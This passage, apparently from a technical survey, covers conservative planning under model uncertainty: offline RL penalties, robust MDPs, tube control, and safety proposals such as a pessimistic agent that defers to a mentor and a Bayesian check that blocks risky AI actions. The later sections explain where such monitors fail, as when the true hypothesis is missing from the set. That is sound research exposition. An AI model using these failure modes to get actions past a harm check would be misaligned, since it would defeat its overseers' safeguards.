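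Lu and colleagues compared MOReL's code with the paper and found that the code has no HALT state and uses a significantly different penalty. MOReL's published scores may therefore be weak evidence of how well the construction covered by the theorem performs.

Penalties still became the usual approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a version of MOPO to train policies for real robots, and as of August 2026 the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents penalties as the common remedy.

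### Seeking the unknown

The same marks can also be used to steer the system toward unreliable regions. R-max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, divides transitions into known and unknown ones, according to how often the system has tried them. But it plans as if every unknown transition led to a state that gives the highest possible reward forever. The planner therefore heads for unknown transitions unless it can get almost as much reward from known ones. After the system has tried a transition enough times, it replaces this assumption with what it observed.

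With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, an R-max planner assigns an untested door a value of 10. If the best familiar policy is worth 5, the robot goes through the door. A MOReL planner treats the same door as leading to HALT, so the robot never opens it.

R-max suits a system that can keep collecting data and survive its mistakes, and it is guaranteed to behave near-optimally after a limited number of poor steps. It would be the worst choice with a fixed dataset, because the system could never replace the imaginary rewards with real ones.

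### Copying an older policy

If the record comes from a policy that already works reasonably well, the system can fall back on that policy wherever data are scarce. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes proposed this method, called SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the old policy. It can redistribute the remaining probability among the actions with enough data.

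Suppose an old policy sends a delivery robot to a charging station on 2 percent of its visits to a junction, and down the left or right corridor on the rest. In 200 recorded visits, the robot went left 120 times, right 76 times and charged 4 times. Charging falls below SPIBB's threshold of 20 recorded uses, so the new policy still charges on 2 percent of visits, on the assumption that the old policy's rare actions served some purpose. On the other 98 percent, it takes whichever corridor has the higher value in the model. A planner that heavily penalised scarce data might never charge there.

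SPIBB guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy does at most slightly worse than the old one. This margin shrinks with the square root of the threshold, so quadrupling the threshold halves it. But a higher threshold leaves fewer decisions where the new policy can improve on the old one. SPIBB copies the old policy's mistakes wherever they are rare in the data, and in its basic form it needs states to recur often enough that it can count visits to them.

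### Models with annotations

Designers of symbolic models often know which parts are uncertain even if they have no data about them. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust Planning with Incomplete Domain Models*, let a designer annotate an action with *possible* preconditions and effects, each of which may or may not be real. With $K$ annotations there are $2^K$ ways to complete the model. If they are all equally likely, the robustness of a plan is

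$$\frac{\text{number of completions in which the plan reaches the goal}}{2^K}.$$

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel through a closed, locked door. The designer is unsure about three things:

- Pushing the door open may require it to be unlocked (a possible precondition, A).
- Swiping a card may unlock the door (a possible effect, B).
- Swiping the card may make the robot drop whatever it is holding (a possible effect, C).

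The robot could pick up the parcel and push the door. It could also pick up the parcel, swipe the card and push, or swipe the card before picking up the parcel. The table shows which of these plans work in each of the eight completions.

| A: lock matters | B: card unlocks | C: card causes drop | Pick up, push | Pick up, swipe, push | Swipe, pick up, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Works | Works | Works |
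| No | No | Yes | Works | Fails | Works |
| No | Yes | No | Works | Works | Works |
| No | Yes | Yes | Works | Fails | Works |
| Yes | No | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fails | Works | Works |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails | Fails | Works |
| **Robustness** | | | **4/8** | **3/8** | **6/8** |

The best plan is to swipe the card before picking up the parcel. Swiping it with the parcel in hand is worse than not swiping at all. Changing the order of these two actions raises the plan's robustness from 3/8 to 6/8, and the robot doesn't have to find out which annotations are real.

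The designer can also give each annotation a probability. If A, B and C are independent and have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the three plans succeed with probabilities of 0.10, 0.74 and 0.82, so pushing without swiping is now the worst plan.

Robustness is the share of possible models in which a plan works, whereas worst-case planning evaluates a plan only in the model least favourable to it. In the example, every plan fails in at least one possible model, so worst-case planning can't distinguish between the plans.

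Counting completions one by one soon becomes impractical, because 30 annotations give more than a billion. Nguyen and colleagues show that computing robustness exactly is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so planners for larger problems have to approximate it. The method also covers only doubts the designer has written down. Without annotation C, the two plans that use the card would look equally good.

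### Are penalties necessary?

Two papers from 2026 argue that penalties make offline learners too cautious, and instead use policies trained on many plausible models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two slot machines. The data cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. If the penalty on uncertainty is large enough, a policy will play that machine forever. A policy trained without the penalty, on many possible versions of the other machine, learns to try that machine a few times and then keep playing whichever is better.

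Suppose the unknown machine is equally likely to pay out 90 percent or 10 percent of the time, and that ten tries are enough to tell which. Over 100 plays, the policy wins an average of 90 times if the machine is good. If the machine is bad, the policy wins an average of once in the ten tries and 45 times afterwards. Across both cases, it averages 68 wins, compared with 50 for the cautious policy. This only works if ten bad plays are acceptable when the policy is put to use.

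Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of 100 models. Each imagined run uses one of them throughout, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer from recent events which model it is in. NEUBAY also marks unreliable regions, and it stops an imagined run when disagreement rises above the highest level found in the recorded data. It then uses its current estimate of the value of continuing, whereas MOReL would assign the low reward of HALT.

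Those value estimates tend to be too high for actions outside the data. Long imagined runs reduce the effect of this error, because an estimate at the end of a run of $H$ steps has a weight of $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY's runs often lasted between 64 and 512 steps. Ni and colleagues also tried stopping them at a much lower level of disagreement, one that 10 percent of the recorded data exceeded. The average score on the main benchmark then fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

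The scores come from simulated robots and place a random policy at about 0 and an expert at about 100. NEUBAY's results depended on the type of data:

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY had a lower average score than the best cautious model-based method in all four groups of tasks. The gap was small for the main set of walking and running robots (80.1 against 83.6), but large for mazes (28.8 against 64.9). The original MOPO scored 70.3 on the main set, so cautious methods have also improved a lot since 2020.

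Ni and colleagues then added a penalty to NEUBAY. On the main set, a small penalty made almost no difference, and the largest lowered the average to 57.4. A penalty did help on data from a half-trained policy for the one-legged hopper, raising the score from 54.2 to 105.8. But it doesn't always help when the data are narrow. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0 over the four tasks where NEUBAY had any success.

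*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also draws from an ensemble, here with ten models. Its algorithm, PSPO, gives more weight to models whose predictions fit its current value estimates. It penalises a policy for differing from the one that produced the data, but doesn't penalise uncertainty. This penalty is a softer version of the idea behind SPIBB, applied everywhere instead of only where data are scarce.

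PSPO had the best score on 13 of 18 datasets. The table compares its average scores with those of MOReL and PMDB, a more recent pessimistic method. Each row averages over three simulated robots. "Replay" data are the record of a policy's training from the start until it reaches a medium level or until training ends.

| Source of the data | MOReL | PMDB | PSPO | Datasets on which PSPO was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
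| Random policy | 31.0 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 0 of 3 |
| Medium policy | 72.5 | 92.2 | 97.2 | 3 of 3 |
| Medium replay | 55.7 | 85.9 | 95.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Full replay | 83.1 | 98.2 | 105.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Medium and expert policies | 97.8 | 110.7 | 112.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Expert policy | 50.5 | 111.1 | 106.6 | 1 of 3 |

Pessimistic methods kept an advantage at the two extremes of data quality. MOReL had the highest score on the hopper's random data, and PMDB did better on average with expert data. Lin and colleagues report that PSPO's overall lead over PMDB is statistically significant, with a $p$-value of 0.029. That value corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

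The two papers differ on poor data. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for low-quality datasets, but PSPO had no lead on any of the random ones. When Lin and colleagues removed PSPO's pull towards the policy in the data, scores on the random datasets fell by a further 13 to 68 percent. The pull therefore does not seem to explain why PSPO had no lead there, even though there is little point in imitating random actions.

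Both methods are still somewhat cautious. NEUBAY stops its simulated runs where the models' predictions differ, and PSPO stays close to the recorded policy. Neither keeps the minimum return that MOPO guarantees in theory. PSPO's predicted returns were consistently higher than its real ones, so an operator couldn't use them to decide whether a policy was good enough to run.

Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing finished policies in the true environment. This is common on these benchmarks, and the methods they compared with did it too, but a system that really has only a fixed record can't test policies this way. Ni and colleagues suggest putting the penalties back when safety is critical.

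## Planning for the worst plausible model

NEUBAY and PSPO each train one policy on many plausible models to do well on average. A robust planner instead looks for the policy that does best under the worst model in its uncertainty set.

Work on this problem, the robust MDP, goes back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Two 2005 papers, *Robust Dynamic Programming* by Garud Iyengar and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to solve a large class of robust MDPs efficiently.

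### A sure payment or a gamble

Suppose a robot can take a sure reward of 5 or try a job that yields 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The robot estimates the chance of success at 0.6, so a certainty-equivalent planner values the job at 6 and tries it. But if the data are consistent with any chance from 0.45 to 0.75, the job may be worth as little as 4.5. The robust planner values the job at 4.5 and takes the sure reward.

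The robust planner bases this choice on the lower end of the range and ignores both the upper end and the estimate of 0.6. If the range were 0.55 to 0.65, the job would be worth at least 5.5 and the planner would try it. It would also try the job if the chance were known to be exactly 0.6, because it guards against epistemic uncertainty about the chance and not against the randomness of the result.

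### The robust Bellman equation

In a longer task, the planner has to allow for the worst case at every step. The robust Bellman equation does this by adding a minimum to the ordinary one:

$$v(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \; \sum_{s'} p(s') \left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s') \right].$$

- The bracket is the reward for reaching $s'$, plus the discounted value of continuing from there.
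- The sum averages the bracket over the possible next states, using the probabilities $p$.
- $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ contains every distribution of next states that the planner considers possible after action $a$ in state $s$, and the minimum picks the least favourable one.
- The maximum picks the action with the best worst case, so $v(s)$ is the highest return that any policy can guarantee from $s$.

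The planner can start from any guess at $v$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds reduce it to less than 1 percent of its original size.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per delivery trip, and each trip carries a chance $q$ of a breakdown that ends deliveries for good. The worst case is the highest plausible $q$, because a working robot is worth more than a broken one. The equation becomes $v = 1 + \gamma(1-q)v$, which gives

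$$v = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1-q)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $q$ estimated at 0.02, deliveries are worth about 34. If $q$ could be as high as 0.03, they are worth about 25 in the worst case. If the planner could instead choose indoor work worth 30, it would pick deliveries under the estimate and indoor work under the robust equation.

The same calculation can also represent risk aversion. Suppose a planner has an exact model but cares only about the average of the worst 80 percent of outcomes at each step. Grand-Clément shows that this is equivalent to a robust MDP in which each probability may rise to at most $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times its estimate. The planner then treats the job's chance of failure as 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the job's value falls from 6 to 5. Someone who sees only the robot's choices may therefore be unable to tell whether it is allowing for errors in its model or avoiding risk.

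### Worst cases as penalties

For some uncertainty sets, the planner can work out the minimum without a search. Suppose $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ contains every distribution within total variation distance $d$ of the estimate $\hat p$. The worst one moves $d$ of the probability from the best next state to the worst. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the robust update is then the ordinary one minus

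$$\gamma d \left( \max_{s'} v(s') - \min_{s'} v(s') \right).$$

The job example has one step and no discounting, so moving 0.15 of the probability from an outcome worth 10 to one worth 0 lowers the value by 1.5, from 6 to 4.5. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) uses a general version of this formula for several ways of measuring distance.

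The formula connects robust planning with penalised models. With rewards between 0 and 1, the robust penalty is at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$, which is the penalty in MOPO's guarantee. MOPO applies this maximum to every doubtful transition, while the robust planner applies a smaller penalty when the possible next states have similar values. If the designer also rules out impossible next states, the penalty is almost zero for a robot that is unsure where it will stop in an open room, because every likely position is about equally good.

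The shortcut can include impossible models. Suppose the job's estimated chance of success is 0.05 and $d$ is still 0.15. The formula gives the job a worst-case value of $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$, although a job that pays 10 or nothing can't lose money. The formula subtracts more probability from success than there is. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring this limit can allow absurd models and make policies unnecessarily cautious.

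They accept this because it saves a lot of computation. Their method improves a policy in small steps, and the computation per step grows with the square of the number of states, as it does without robustness. If general convex optimisation is used to find the worst case, the computation grows with the fourth power. In their experiments, the updates were about a hundred times faster than those of earlier robust methods of this type.

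### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation uses a separate worst case for each state and action. This is only correct if the true transition probabilities could also vary separately, an assumption called *rectangularity*. The name comes from the rectangle, which contains every combination of a horizontal position from one interval and a vertical position from another. Researchers often describe the worst case as the choice of an imaginary opponent called "nature". Under rectangularity, nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other.

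Two versions of the set are common. In an *sa-rectangular* set, used in the equation above, nature chooses separately for every state-action pair. In an *s-rectangular* set, it chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked.

Suppose a robot faces two doors and knows that exactly one leads to a reward. An s-rectangular set can include this knowledge. If the robot always picks the same door, it may get nothing, but if it tosses a coin, it has a 50 percent chance of the reward whichever door is right. The best robust policy is therefore random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. An sa-rectangular set can't link the two doors, so its worst model has no reward behind either door, and no policy can guarantee any chance of the reward.

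Both versions ignore links between states. Suppose a drone flies east with a parcel, then flies back, earning 1 for each flight with a tailwind. On each flight, the wind blows from the west with probability $p$ and otherwise from the east. The outward flight then earns $p$ on average and the return flight earns $1-p$. Even if $p$ can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75, the round trip earns 1 on average, because these two amounts always add up to 1.

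A rectangular set allows a different $p$ for each flight. In the worst case, $p$ is 0.45 on the outward flight, which earns 0.45, and 0.75 on the return flight, which earns 0.25. The total is $0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70$, although no single value of $p$ gives this result. If the drone could earn a sure 0.9 by staying at the depot, the robust planner would keep it there and lose 0.1 per trip compared with flying.

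Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) argue in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that rectangular sets are especially pessimistic when transitions in different states depend on the same underlying factors, as they do in many applications. For a robot, these factors could include wind, floor friction and battery condition.

Rectangularity can also be a sensible choice, because conditions may change between steps. For convex rectangular sets, Grand-Clément shows that a policy planned for one fixed but unknown model keeps the same guaranteed return even if the model can change within the set at every step.

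### Why planners rarely do without it

If nature's choices in different states can be linked arbitrarily, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément proves this using the classic problem of deciding whether a traveller can visit every town on a map exactly once and return home.

Suppose a robot earns 1 each time it is in its home town, and nature chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of entering each town must add up to 1, just like the probabilities of leaving it. This rule links the towns, because a road that nature uses in one place leaves less probability for roads elsewhere. Nature wants to keep the robot away from home for as long as possible. With $n$ towns, it can't push the return below

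$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n},$$

and it can reach this limit only if there is a round trip through all the towns. Computing the worst case therefore solves the puzzle, which is NP-hard. For problems of this kind, nobody knows a method that is fast on every large example.

Links can also make memory useful. Suppose the robot comes back to the two doors every second step, and the same door is good each time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, choosing a door by coin toss at every visit guarantees an expected return of 2.37. Tossing the coin only at the first visit, then remembering which door is good, guarantees 4.29.

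The robust Bellman equation still gives 2.37 because it also treats mixtures of the two cases as possible. In one such mixture, each door works half the time, so the planner learns nothing from the first visit. Grand-Clément proves that a robust planner needs no memory if the set is s-rectangular and convex, meaning that it actually contains all such mixtures. If the designer knows that one door always works and the other never does, the equation does not use that knowledge.

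*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones the equation can handle for every possible reward function. Other sets require different methods or restrictions on the task.

### Sets between the two extremes

Goyal and Grand-Clement use a factor model, called *r-rectangular*, in which each transition distribution is a known mixture of $r$ basic distributions and nature chooses the basic distributions. For a robot on a patchy floor, one basic distribution might describe dry surfaces and another wet surfaces. If a cell is 30 percent wet, its transition distribution is 30 percent of the wet one and 70 percent of the dry one. If nature makes wet surfaces more slippery, it must do so across the whole floor.

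They give an efficient algorithm for this model, and in two numerical examples their policies did better than those from an s-rectangular set, in the worst case and under the estimated model. The algorithm relies on rewards depending only on the state and action. Grand-Clément shows that without this condition, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with a single basic distribution.

Under this condition, the links do not matter. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that every policy has the same worst case under the factor model as under the smallest rectangular set that contains it. A next state with a low value is bad for the robot wherever it came from, so nature's worst choice for each basic distribution favours the same bad states everywhere, and separate choices could not make the outcome worse. The improvement that Goyal and Grand-Clément measured must therefore have come from a better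 choice of set, and a rectangular set could have matched it. The drone is different because its reward depends on the wind during the flight, so a west wind helps on the way out and hurts on the way back.

Another approach is the "lightning does not strike twice" model, in which the probabilities can depart from their estimates at most $k$ times. Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries, each worth 1 under the estimate and 0.5 in the worst case. A rectangular set allows all ten to go badly, for a total of 5. If at most two can go badly, the worst total is 9. The planner can solve this problem with an ordinary robust Bellman equation by adding the number of departures so far to the state.

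The *k-rectangular* model generalises this idea. The history can leave at most $k$ different uncertainty sets for the rest of the task, so the planner needs at most $k$ copies of each state. In the delivery example, zero, one or two departures may have happened, so there are three possible sets.

Both models require the planner to observe the transition probabilities that nature chose, which Grand-Clément considers an important limitation. A robot can detect that it slipped, but not whether the chance of slipping was 2 or 20 percent. For k-rectangular sets, $k$ can also be very large, and it is unclear how to extend the model to tasks without a fixed end.

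### Choosing the size of the set

Grand-Clément describes a common way to build the set from data. The designer estimates each transition probability from past observations, puts a confidence interval around it, and includes every model within the intervals. Transitions with fewer observations get wider intervals. If the robot succeeded at the job in 24 of 40 tries, the usual 95 percent interval is

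$$0.6 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{40}} \approx 0.6 \pm 0.15,$$

which is the range in the example. With four times as many tries and the same success rate, the range would be half as wide, and the robust planner would try the job.

A planner relies on many estimates at once, and the set contains the true dynamics only if every interval is right. The icy grid has 40 state-action pairs. If each has an independent 95 percent interval, the chance that all 40 are right is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13 percent. To have at least a 95 percent chance that the whole set is right, the designer can give each interval an error rate of $0.05/40$. The range for the job then widens from 0.45–0.75 to about 0.35–0.85.

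A set of this size can be very pessimistic because it includes the model in which all 40 estimates are wrong by the maximum amount in the harmful direction, which would almost never happen if the errors were independent.

In return, the planner gets a guarantee that remains valid after it has searched through every policy. Let $z^*$ be the lowest expected return of the chosen policy over all the dynamics in the set. If the true dynamics are in the set, the policy's real expected return can't be lower than $z^*$. So if the set has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true dynamics, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the policy earns $z^*$ or more on average. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when a planner picks the most overrated of many plans, but the robust guarantee depends only on whether the set contains the true dynamics, which doesn't change with the choice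 of policy.

### When the truth lies outside the set

If the true dynamics are outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the sure payment is 4 instead of 5. The robust planner tries the job, since the job's worst case is an average of 4.5. If the true chance of success is 0.44, just below the range, the job earns 4.4 on average, which is less than that worst case but still better than 4. If the true chance is 0.3, the job earns 3 on average, which is worse than the sure payment.

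Suppose the set doesn't contain the true dynamics but includes a model close to them at every state and action. The real return can then fall below $z^*$ by at most the simulation lemma's bound on that model's error in predicting a policy's return.

Planning for the worst model in the set doesn't help if every model in it has the wrong form. Confidence intervals account for having too few observations, but they are valid only if the observations come from the same conditions as the task. If the robot collected all its data on a dry floor, more of the same data will only shrink the set around a dry-floor model, and widening the intervals a little won't add a model of an icy floor.

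### Tubes around a path

A robot near a wall usually has to stay clear of it on every run, whatever errors the model makes within some limit, so a good expected return is not enough. Control engineers handle this by planning a path for a simplified model of the robot and calculating how far the real robot can stray from that path. The region around the path that is guaranteed to contain the real robot is called a *tube*.

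In *tube model predictive control*, the planner describes the robot's motion as

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ covers both outside disturbances and errors in the model. The designer assumes a limit on the size of $w_t$. The planner chooses an ideal path $z_t$ with controls $v_t$ as if $w_t$ were zero, and a feedback rule pulls the real robot back towards the path:

$$u_t = v_t + K(x_t - z_t).$$

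The deviation $e_t = x_t - z_t$ then follows $e_{t+1} = (A+BK)e_t + w_t$. Neither the path nor the obstacles appear in this equation, so the designer can work out the largest possible deviation before the robot starts.

Suppose a robot's position changes by the distance it is told to move, plus an error of up to 0.15 m per step. The feedback removes half of the deviation at each step, so

$$|e_{t+1}| \le 0.5\,|e_t| + 0.15.$$

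If the robot starts on the path, the deviation cannot exceed $0.15/(1-0.5) = 0.3$ m. Without feedback, the errors could add up to 1.5 m after ten steps.

The planner has to leave a margin of 0.3 m on each side of the robot, so a robot 0.5 m wide needs a gap of at least 1.1 m. The robot would fit through a 0.9 m doorway, but the planner has to look for another route. The feedback also needs up to 0.15 m of the robot's movement per step. If the robot can move at most 0.5 m per step, the ideal path may use only 0.35 m.

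Mayne, Seron and Raković developed a well-known version of this method in *Robust Model Predictive Control of Constrained Linear Systems with Bounded Disturbances* (2005). Their controller replans at every step and can also move the starting point of the ideal path, as long as the real robot stays inside the tube around it. The controller can always use the rest of the previous plan with a safe final step added, so replanning can't leave the robot without a safe plan, as it can in ordinary model predictive control.

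The largest deviation is harder to calculate for robots with more complicated dynamics. FaSTrack, which Herbert, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculates it in advance by solving a game. In the game, a simple point moves in whatever way makes it hardest to follow, the wind pushes in the worst direction, and the robot stays as close to the point as it can. The solution gives a maximum distance, called the *tracking error bound*, and a table of the controls that keep the robot within it. During the task, a fast planner finds a path for the point, with every obstacle enlarged by the bound.

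This allows fast planning with a crude model while keeping a guarantee for the real robot. But the bound covers every movement the point could make, so it may be much larger than necessary for a gentle path. The advance computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, unless the designer can split the dynamics into smaller parts.

Both methods allow any disturbance within the limit at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps, just as rectangular sets do for transitions. This is too pessimistic if the errors usually cancel out, but correct if a steady wind pushes the robot the same way at every step. The guarantee again holds only if the disturbance stays within the assumed limit. If the error in the example is really 0.25 m per step, the deviation can reach 0.5 m, and a robot passing through a 1.1 m gap can hit the side.

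### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In robust MDPs and tube control, a designer defines the uncertainty set for a known task. Some AI safety researchers have proposed similar methods for agents that have to learn about an unfamiliar world, where designers can't list everything that might go wrong.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world models and a prior probability for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule as it observes the world. At each step, it takes models in order of decreasing probability until their total probability exceeds a number $\beta$ just below 1. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward across these models is highest. A higher $\beta$ includes less probable models and makes the agent more cautious.

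An agent that plans for the worst plausible model might be too cautious to learn anything, so it can hand control to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. It does this roughly when the mentor seems likely to achieve more than the agent can guarantee by itself.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that it asks for help less and less often. They also prove that if $\beta$ is high enough, the agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause a given kind of unprecedented event. The designers don't have to describe the event to the agent.

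The proof uses pairs of models that differ only in what follows the event. Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain valve. If the list contains a model in which opening the valve is harmless, it also contains a version in which opening it reduces all later rewards to zero, the lowest possible. Both versions make the same predictions as long as the valve stays shut, so no observation during that time can change their relative probability, even if the harmless version starts out 100 times as probable as the other.

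If these were the only two models, their probabilities would be about 0.990 and 0.010. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent would consider only the harmless version and might open the valve. With $\beta = 0.995$, it would consider both, and in the worst case it would lose all its future reward by opening the valve.

The guarantees require the agent's list of models to contain the true world, and a second list to contain the mentor's true policy. The first list must also contain disastrous versions of the world, like the one with the valve, with enough prior probability for $\beta$ to include them. A list of all computer programs, with more prior probability on shorter ones, would meet this last requirement for events that are easy to describe, but no real system could run the necessary calculations.

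Choosing $\beta$ is also hard. If it is too low, the agent may ignore the disastrous version. If it is too high, the agent will consider so many strange disasters that it leaves nearly everything to the mentor. Almost any action is new in some respect, and the theory doesn't distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty. The agent also relies on the mentor to set good precedents. If the mentor has opened the valve before, the result no longer applies to opening it.

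### Limits on harm from a cautious hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a separate check on an AI system's actions. Before each action, the check estimates the chance of harm and blocks the action if it is too risky. The system proposing the actions doesn't have to be pessimistic itself and can be built by someone else.

Suppose there are three hypotheses about what a proposed action will do.

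| Hypothesis | Probability given the data | Chance of harm under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 |

The most probable hypothesis, A, puts the chance of harm at 0.1 percent, and the average over all three is about 1.2 percent. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a hypothesis that is both plausible and cautious. They multiply each hypothesis's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and pick the one with the largest product. Here that is C, so the check uses C's 90 percent chance of harm and blocks the action.

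This estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm whenever the true hypothesis is at least as probable as the chosen one. The chosen hypothesis has the larger product of probability and predicted chance of harm, so if it isn't more probable than the true one, it must predict at least as high a chance of harm. If the observations are independent and come from the same source, and the true hypothesis had a prior probability above zero, it eventually becomes the most probable. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data this takes.

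Data from an acting system are usually not independent, because its actions affect what it sees. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a set of plausible hypotheses and take the highest chance of harm that any of them gives. In a slightly simplified version, the set contains every hypothesis whose current probability is at least

$$\delta \times (\text{prior probability of the true hypothesis}).$$

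There is at least a $1-\delta$ chance that the true hypothesis stays in this set forever. For its probability to fall to a twentieth of its starting value, the data would have to be 20 times less likely under it than under the system's overall prediction. When the true hypothesis produces the data, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20. If the prior probability of the truth is 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.0005, and the set can contain at most 2,000 hypotheses.

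Nobody knows the prior probability of the true hypothesis, and for a detailed theory of the world it could be extremely small. If it were $10^{-30}$, the threshold would be so low that the set could contain an enormous number of hypotheses, some of which would probably predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems, along with computing the probabilities and searching for the cautious hypothesis. They tested the check only on a small simulated choice problem, which doesn't show whether it would work for a large AI system.

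The method also needs a definition of harm, unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent. The limit applies to each action separately. If the check allows a 0.1 percent chance of harm per action, the chance of at least one harmful result over 1,000 independent actions can be as high as 63 percent.

### Is the truth on the list?

Both proposals assume that the true model is one of those the system considers. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant argue that this is unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world it models. The agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world, and a complete model would also have to include the agent itself.

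A limit on harm can hold even if no hypothesis in the set is exactly true, as long as one of them predicts at least as much harm as the action would really cause. A designer could therefore add deliberately pessimistic hypotheses without knowing which is right, although each one makes the system more likely to block harmless actions.

Without such a hypothesis, learning can make things worse. If none of the system's models is true, Bayes' rule tends to favour those that best fit what the system usually sees. These models may all be accurate in ordinary conditions but wrong about a rare disaster. As the system becomes more confident in them, it drops the others and approves the harmful action because none of the models it still considers predicts harm.

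## What conservative planning costs

A robust planner usually does worse than a certainty-equivalent one when the estimated model is right. In the job example, the robot takes a sure reward of 5 although it estimates that the job is worth 6. If that estimate is correct, the robot gives up 17 percent of the possible reward each time it makes this choice. In other tasks, caution barely reduces the reward, or reduces it greatly because the robot stops moving.

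### Trusting an estimate in linear control

The clearest comparison comes from linear systems with quadratic costs. The state follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ plus noise, and the cost grows with the size of both the state $x_t$ and the action $u_t$. The best policy is a fixed rule, $u_t = K_\star x_t$.

Suppose the controller's estimates of $A$ and $B$ are each off by at most $\varepsilon$. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, treating the estimates as true raises the average cost per step by at most $C_2\varepsilon^2$. An earlier result by Sarah Dean and colleagues gives a bound of roughly $C_1\varepsilon$ for a controller designed to withstand errors of this size. Both constants depend on the system. The error is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so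 a hundred times as much data makes the first bound a hundred times smaller but the second only ten times smaller.

The extra cost grows with the square of the model error because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. A model error of $\varepsilon$ shifts the controller's rule $K$ away from the optimal rule $K_\star$ by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The cost varies smoothly with $K$ and has zero slope at $K_\star$, so near $K_\star$ the extra cost is proportional to $(K-K_\star)^2$, and therefore to $\varepsilon^2$.

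Take a system with one state and one control, $x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t + w_t$, where the noise $w_t$ has a variance of 1 and each step costs $x_t^2 + u_t^2$. If the controller sets $u_t = -kx_t$, the average cost is

$$J = \frac{1+k^2}{1-(a-k)^2},$$

as long as $a-k$ lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range the state grows without limit. For $a = 1$ the best $k$ is 0.618, and the cost is 1.618. A controller that believes $a$ is 1.05 pays 0.3 percent more than this. At 1.1 it pays 1.3 percent more, and at 1.2 it pays 5.2 percent more, so each doubling of the error makes the loss about four times as large.

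A simple robust controller for the same system picks the $k$ with the lowest worst-case cost over a range of values of $a$. The table compares the two controllers when the estimate of $a$ is 1.

| Range the robust controller allows for | True $a$ | Certainty-equivalent cost | Robust cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| | 1.0 | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
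| | 1.1 | 1.80 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.45 | 3.13 | 1.08 |
| | 1.0 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| | 1.6 | 38.7 | 3.13 | 2.90 |

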